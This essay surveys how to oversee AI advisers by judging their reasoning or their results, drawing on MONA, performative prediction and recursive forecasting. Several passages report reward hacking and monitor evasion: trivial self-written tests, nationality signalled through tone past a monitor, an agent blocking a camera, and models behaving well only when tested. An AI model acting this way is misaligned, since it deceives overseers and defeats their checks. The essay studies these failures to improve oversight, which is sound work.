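If an AI adviser recommends that a company build a factory, the company may not learn for five years whether the advice was good, but it must decide much sooner whether to follow the next recommendation. Until the results arrive, it can judge only the adviser's reasoning.

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) uses the example of an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. Its authors, Stuhlmüller and Byun, worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. They describe three ways to train such an adviser:

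1. Outcome supervision trains it on business returns or another long-term measure, so it learns to recommend what looks good in hindsight.
2. Process supervision trains it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them thoroughly.
3. A mixture trains it on decisions that people made beforehand, then uses a separate model's prediction of long-term results to choose between options that look about equally good.

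### The case for judging the reasoning

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that outcome data is scarcest where good advice matters most. A company can easily collect millions of outcomes for how long people watch videos, but nobody can collect thousands for AI policy or for the effects of a vaccine over thirty years. If developers train AI only on outcomes, it will improve fastest at tasks like holding attention and persuading people.

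Process supervision avoids waiting for outcomes if developers can break a long task into short ones that people can check. To find out whether iron supplements help, for example, a system could search for studies, check whether each was a randomized trial on similar people, and discard those that weren't. People already trust some work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

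The other argument is that a system trained on results eventually learns to game the way they are measured. A business adviser rewarded for annual profit might recommend putting off repairs. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry most about far more capable systems, which might tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions to get good evaluations.

They concede that training a whole system on results will almost always score best on any single measure. A developer can start with parts that people understand and then adjust them together to raise the score, but the parts lose their separate meanings in the process. Image recognition and language processing had already moved from structured systems to ones trained as a whole.

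### What has happened since 2022

Developers have mostly chosen to reward models for results rather than for each step of their reasoning. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts that Lightman and colleagues showed in 2023 that feedback on every step of a mathematical solution worked better than feedback on the final answer. But final answers are much easier to mark. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes outcome rewards as the scalable choice for training reasoning models, although they also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

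Training on results can teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded models only for their final judgment of a piece of work, then tested whether they could find the first mistake in it. On tasks where an AI agent acts over many steps, the models' accuracy rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics because agents, like business plans, often fail through a missing action or too little evidence, with no single step that is clearly wrong.

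*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that step-by-step marking leads to the best final results only if the actions that score highest over the whole task are also the best for the outcome. An overseer who looks only at the latest information can break this condition, for instance by approving an expansion after one good quarter even though an earlier trial failed. Without final results, nobody can confirm that an overseer ranks the options correctly.

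### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Marking each step does not prevent gaming if training also counts the rewards from later steps. An adviser could then take a first step that looks good and also makes its later steps easier to score well on. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a remedy at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method changes what training maximizes at each step:

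ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps
MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the step will be, and it doesn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. An adviser trained this way can still learn to recommend a pilot project before a launch, because the overseer expects the pilot to help. It gains nothing from recommending a reporting system that would make its future advice look better than it is, unless the overseer likes that system for other reasons.

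Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, scoring both the same way. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, even if they were not thorough, and for passing its own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on tests it had not written.

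In another setting, the model summarized an invented loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any hint of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Deciding by whether an applicant's income exceeded expenses gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

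MONA reached roughly that score. The ordinary model scored higher without alerting the monitor, because it had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a more negative tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

The last setting was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, while the MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, MONA did the task less reliably. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead helped, but planning too far ahead brought back the cheating.

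MONA's drawback is that the adviser cannot learn good strategies that the overseer does not understand. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its best moves, Move 37, at first looked like a blunder to top players, so overseers would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues expect systems trained with MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinarily trained ones, almost by definition, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They designed it for later systems whose plans people cannot reliably evaluate.

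MONA also leaves the adviser with a reason to persuade the overseer that a single bad step is good. The experiments do not show how well MONA would work for business advice, because each had a known trick for the AI to avoid and lasted at most a few dozen steps.

### Why approval must not use results

Basing the overseer's approval on what happens next can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting, where the approval depended on the decision that a fixed copy of a model made from each summary. The model in training learned to signal nationality to the fixed copy through its tone. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer the overseer's foresight to the simulated consequences that Liang and colleagues used for shopping advice.

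A prediction market could cause the same problem. If the overseer asked traders to forecast a loan summary's score, the traders might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high one. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

### What late results can add

A company that keeps results out of training could still collect them for other purposes, such as a public record of calibration. For each recommendation, the adviser would state the probability of success, how success would be measured and when, and an outside body would store this statement before the client acted. Once results arrived, anyone could check the whole record, and the company could not publish only the successes.

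A company could also score its overseers. Suppose that recommendations an overseer rated highly succeed 65% of the time and those rated lower succeed 55% of the time. With about 370 recommendations in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it found no difference after several thousand results, the overseer's ratings would be a poor guide to success, and an adviser trained on them would be learning to please the overseer.

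These scores could gradually reintroduce gaming. An overseer who sees that profits rose after the company delayed repairs may start to approve advice to delay them. This shift is easier to notice than gaming by the adviser, because the overseer can explain each approval, but it still rewards advice that only looks successful.

### How much bad advice a success rate can hide

Counting successes is a weak defense against an adviser that sometimes misleads on purpose. Suppose sound advice succeeds 60% of the time, bad advice 40%, and 5% of recommendations are deliberately bad. The overall success rate is then:

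0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 59%

An auditor has to detect a fall of one percentage point. With a success rate of 60%, a single result has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the standard error after n results is √(0.24 ÷ n). One percentage point equals 1.96 standard errors when:

n = 1.96² × 0.24 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 9,200

Even then, the auditor would miss the problem about half the time. The number rises steeply as bad advice becomes rarer:

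| Share of advice that is bad | Overall success rate | Results needed to reach 1.96 standard errors | Results needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | about 580 | about 1,190 |
| 10% | 58% | about 2,300 | about 4,700 |
| 5% | 59% | about 9,200 | about 18,900 |
| 1% | 59.8% | about 230,000 | about 470,000 |

A company that receives 200 recommendations a year would need 46 years to collect 9,200 results. A seller with 1,000 such clients would give that many recommendations in under three weeks, though it would still have to wait for the results.

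The table also assumes that the auditor knows exactly how often sound advice succeeds. If the auditor must estimate this rate from an equally large set of advice known to be sound, each set needs about 18,400 results. A mild recession could also lower the success rate by a point by affecting many clients at once. Because a success rate counts every decision equally, it could miss an adviser that saves its bad advice for the most important decisions.

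Closely examining a random sample of recommendations takes far fewer cases. If 5% are bad, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If investigators recognize only one bad recommendation in five, they need a sample of 299 for the same chance of catching one. The company should draw the sample after the adviser has given its advice, so that the adviser cannot take more care with those cases.

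Investigators cannot rely on the result alone, because sound advice also fails 40% of the time, but they can use it to decide where to look. If a factory failed because the area ran short of water, they can check whether the adviser saw the water forecasts and left them out. If they also wrongly flag 2% of honest advice, a sample of 299 would produce about six false suspicions for every three correct ones.

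### Advice that changes its own result

Results are harder to interpret when the advice affects them. Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes this argument and the research that followed.

Some of these forecasts help bring about what they predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the property site Zillow, whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic jam is forecast there.

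In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a forecast can allow for its own influence. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.7 points, because lenders withdraw. A published forecast of 10% would be wrong, since the chance would rise to 17%. A forecast of 33.3% would be exactly right:

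10 + 0.7 × 33.3 = 33.3

But publishing that forecast would more than triple the company's chance of failing. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that developers can always find calibrated forecasts of this kind efficiently, and warns that these forecasts are not always desirable.

An adviser scored on accuracy could exploit this influence. Suppose that if it gives a new product a 60% chance of success, the company funds the product well and it succeeds 60% of the time. If it says 10%, the company spends little and the product succeeds 10% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the 10% forecast has the better expected Brier score (0.09 against 0.24, where lower is better), so training on the score would teach the adviser to be pessimistic about new products.

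Good warnings can also look like mistakes. If the adviser says a machine will probably break down and the company repairs it in time, the record shows a wrong forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that some predictions, such as those of illness, are meant to change what happens.

One remedy is to seal a random share of the forecasts until the results are known. Nobody can act on a sealed forecast, so its score measures only how well it predicted events. Comparing the sealed cases with the others shows how much the advice changed events. The company has to do without the forecast in the sealed cases, which it may accept for routine decisions but not for a merger. Sealed forecasts also cannot show whether the recommended action was better than the alternatives, which requires a forecast of what would happen under each option.

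### Questions that nobody will score

An adviser with an excellent record may still give poor answers to questions that nobody will check soon. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem, which forecasts the next month better than the best human forecasters. When someone asks it in August about a November election, it gives a polished, persuasive answer that ignores things its own short-term forecasts suggest it knows.

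In the story, Requiem's developers always rewarded it shortly after it answered. They used the actual result for questions that resolved within a month and another model's opinion of the answer for later ones. Requiem therefore learned to be accurate on short-term questions and impressive on longer-term ones.

Arun proposes replacing a distant forecast with a chain of short ones:

1. In August, the model predicts what it will forecast in September about its October forecast.
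2. In September, it predicts its October forecast, and the developers score the August answer against this prediction.
3. In October, it forecasts the election, and the developers score the September answer against that forecast.
4. In November, they score the October forecast against the election result.

Each answer gets a score within a month. If the model expects its later forecasts to be accurate, its best strategy at every step is to give its honest estimate of the election result. Consistent biases can add up along the chain, although training on each month's error should reduce them. The method also works only if the model believes the developers will score it as described, if the developers keep control of the scoring, and if the forecasts do not affect the election. Arun reports no experiment.

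The problem also occurs outside forecasting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The trainers could not have seen the difference until somebody moved the coin.

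Overseers can test for this by checking some tasks the model has no reason to expect them to check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) suggests training models under deliberately weak oversight and then evaluating them more thoroughly. If behavior gets much worse on tasks the weak overseers could not check, developers should expect a similar drop on tasks nobody can check.

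It also suggests using forecasting as a test. Developers would not train the model to forecast, then would give it plenty of resources and ask for its best forecasts. Good results would suggest that the model applies its abilities even where nobody has rewarded it for that. But a developer who trains on thousands of resolved forecasting questions, as several groups now do, can no longer use forecasting as an independent test. Redwood Research suggests training on some kinds of task and testing on others. These tests assume the model is not deliberately faking good behavior, because a model that recognized a test could behave well only during the test.

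### Results for a model that is no longer in use

By the time a model's record is long enough to judge its advice, the company may be using a different model. If a developer releases a new model every six months and a recommendation takes two years to show results, a model's first results come in when its fourth successor is released.

The old model's record is some evidence about the new model, especially if the training method has not changed. But small changes can matter a great deal, as with the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Testing the new model on the old questions takes less time than waiting for new outcomes, but the answers may already be in its training data.

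A developer's record over several releases is more relevant, but it grows slowly. If six releases in a row turned out to be trustworthy, the chance that the next one is not could still be as high as 39%. (At that rate, six good releases in a row would happen 5% of the time.)

Overseers and their procedures usually outlast models. A company that has scored its overseers' approvals for five years has some evidence of how well they will judge the next adviser, provided the new adviser's arguments are not much more persuasive than the old one's. Arun's chain can also continue across releases, since a newer model can make the next forecast, which scores the previous one.

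### The case for trusting a forecasting record

The strongest argument for relying on track records is that overseers are easy to impress. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts' predictions in the 1980s because eminent analysts disagreed about basic facts of the cold war. The experts' forecasts turned out to be barely better than chance. Harford argues that experts and language models are both good at giving plausible justifications, and that predictions test real skill. Plausible justifications are a problem for process supervision, which depends on the overseer seeing through them.

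Astral Codex Ten, which reported the startups' trading profits, also argues for using AI forecasters as advisers. It says it would be foolish to doubt a proven forecaster on the kinds of questions it has been tested on, such as who will win an election. It also argues that a forecasting record would give developers a neutral way to let AI systems express opinions, because they could choose whichever method predicts best instead of building in their own politics.

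The essay suggests that such an adviser should forecast the results of each option and leave the choice to the user. Asked whether to marry someone, it might say that the couple has an 85% chance of divorcing within five years. For a business, this would separate the adviser's forecasts, which the company can eventually check, from the company's judgment about what it wants.

AI forecasts are also cheap enough to compare. In the essay's example, FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. All three may share a mistake, but a company that could never afford a panel of human superforecasters could compare several AI forecasters on every major decision and look more closely whenever they disagree. According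 to the essay, prediction markets should also help settle such disagreements, because the forecasters that make money there have shown they are better.

An adviser's track record is useful even if it is imperfect. A record of several hundred independent forecasts can rule out many poor forecasters, though it would miss an adviser that misleads in one case out of twenty. A company that ignores track records still has to choose an adviser, and would have to rely on reputation and on how convincing the advice sounds.

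The author doubts forecasts on questions unlike those in the record. Asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The author, whose movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, did not accept these forecasts, arguing that the question was too unusual for the systems and that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on the future of AI before. That argument is fair, but people can make it whenever they dislike a forecast. A company could prevent this by deciding in advance which kinds of question it will trust the record on.

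Harford adds that forecasting is valuable even when a machine could do it better, because it forces people to think through the possibilities. Tetlock and colleagues have found that forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarized. Overseers could keep this benefit by writing down their own forecast before seeing the adviser's, which would also give the company a score for each of them.
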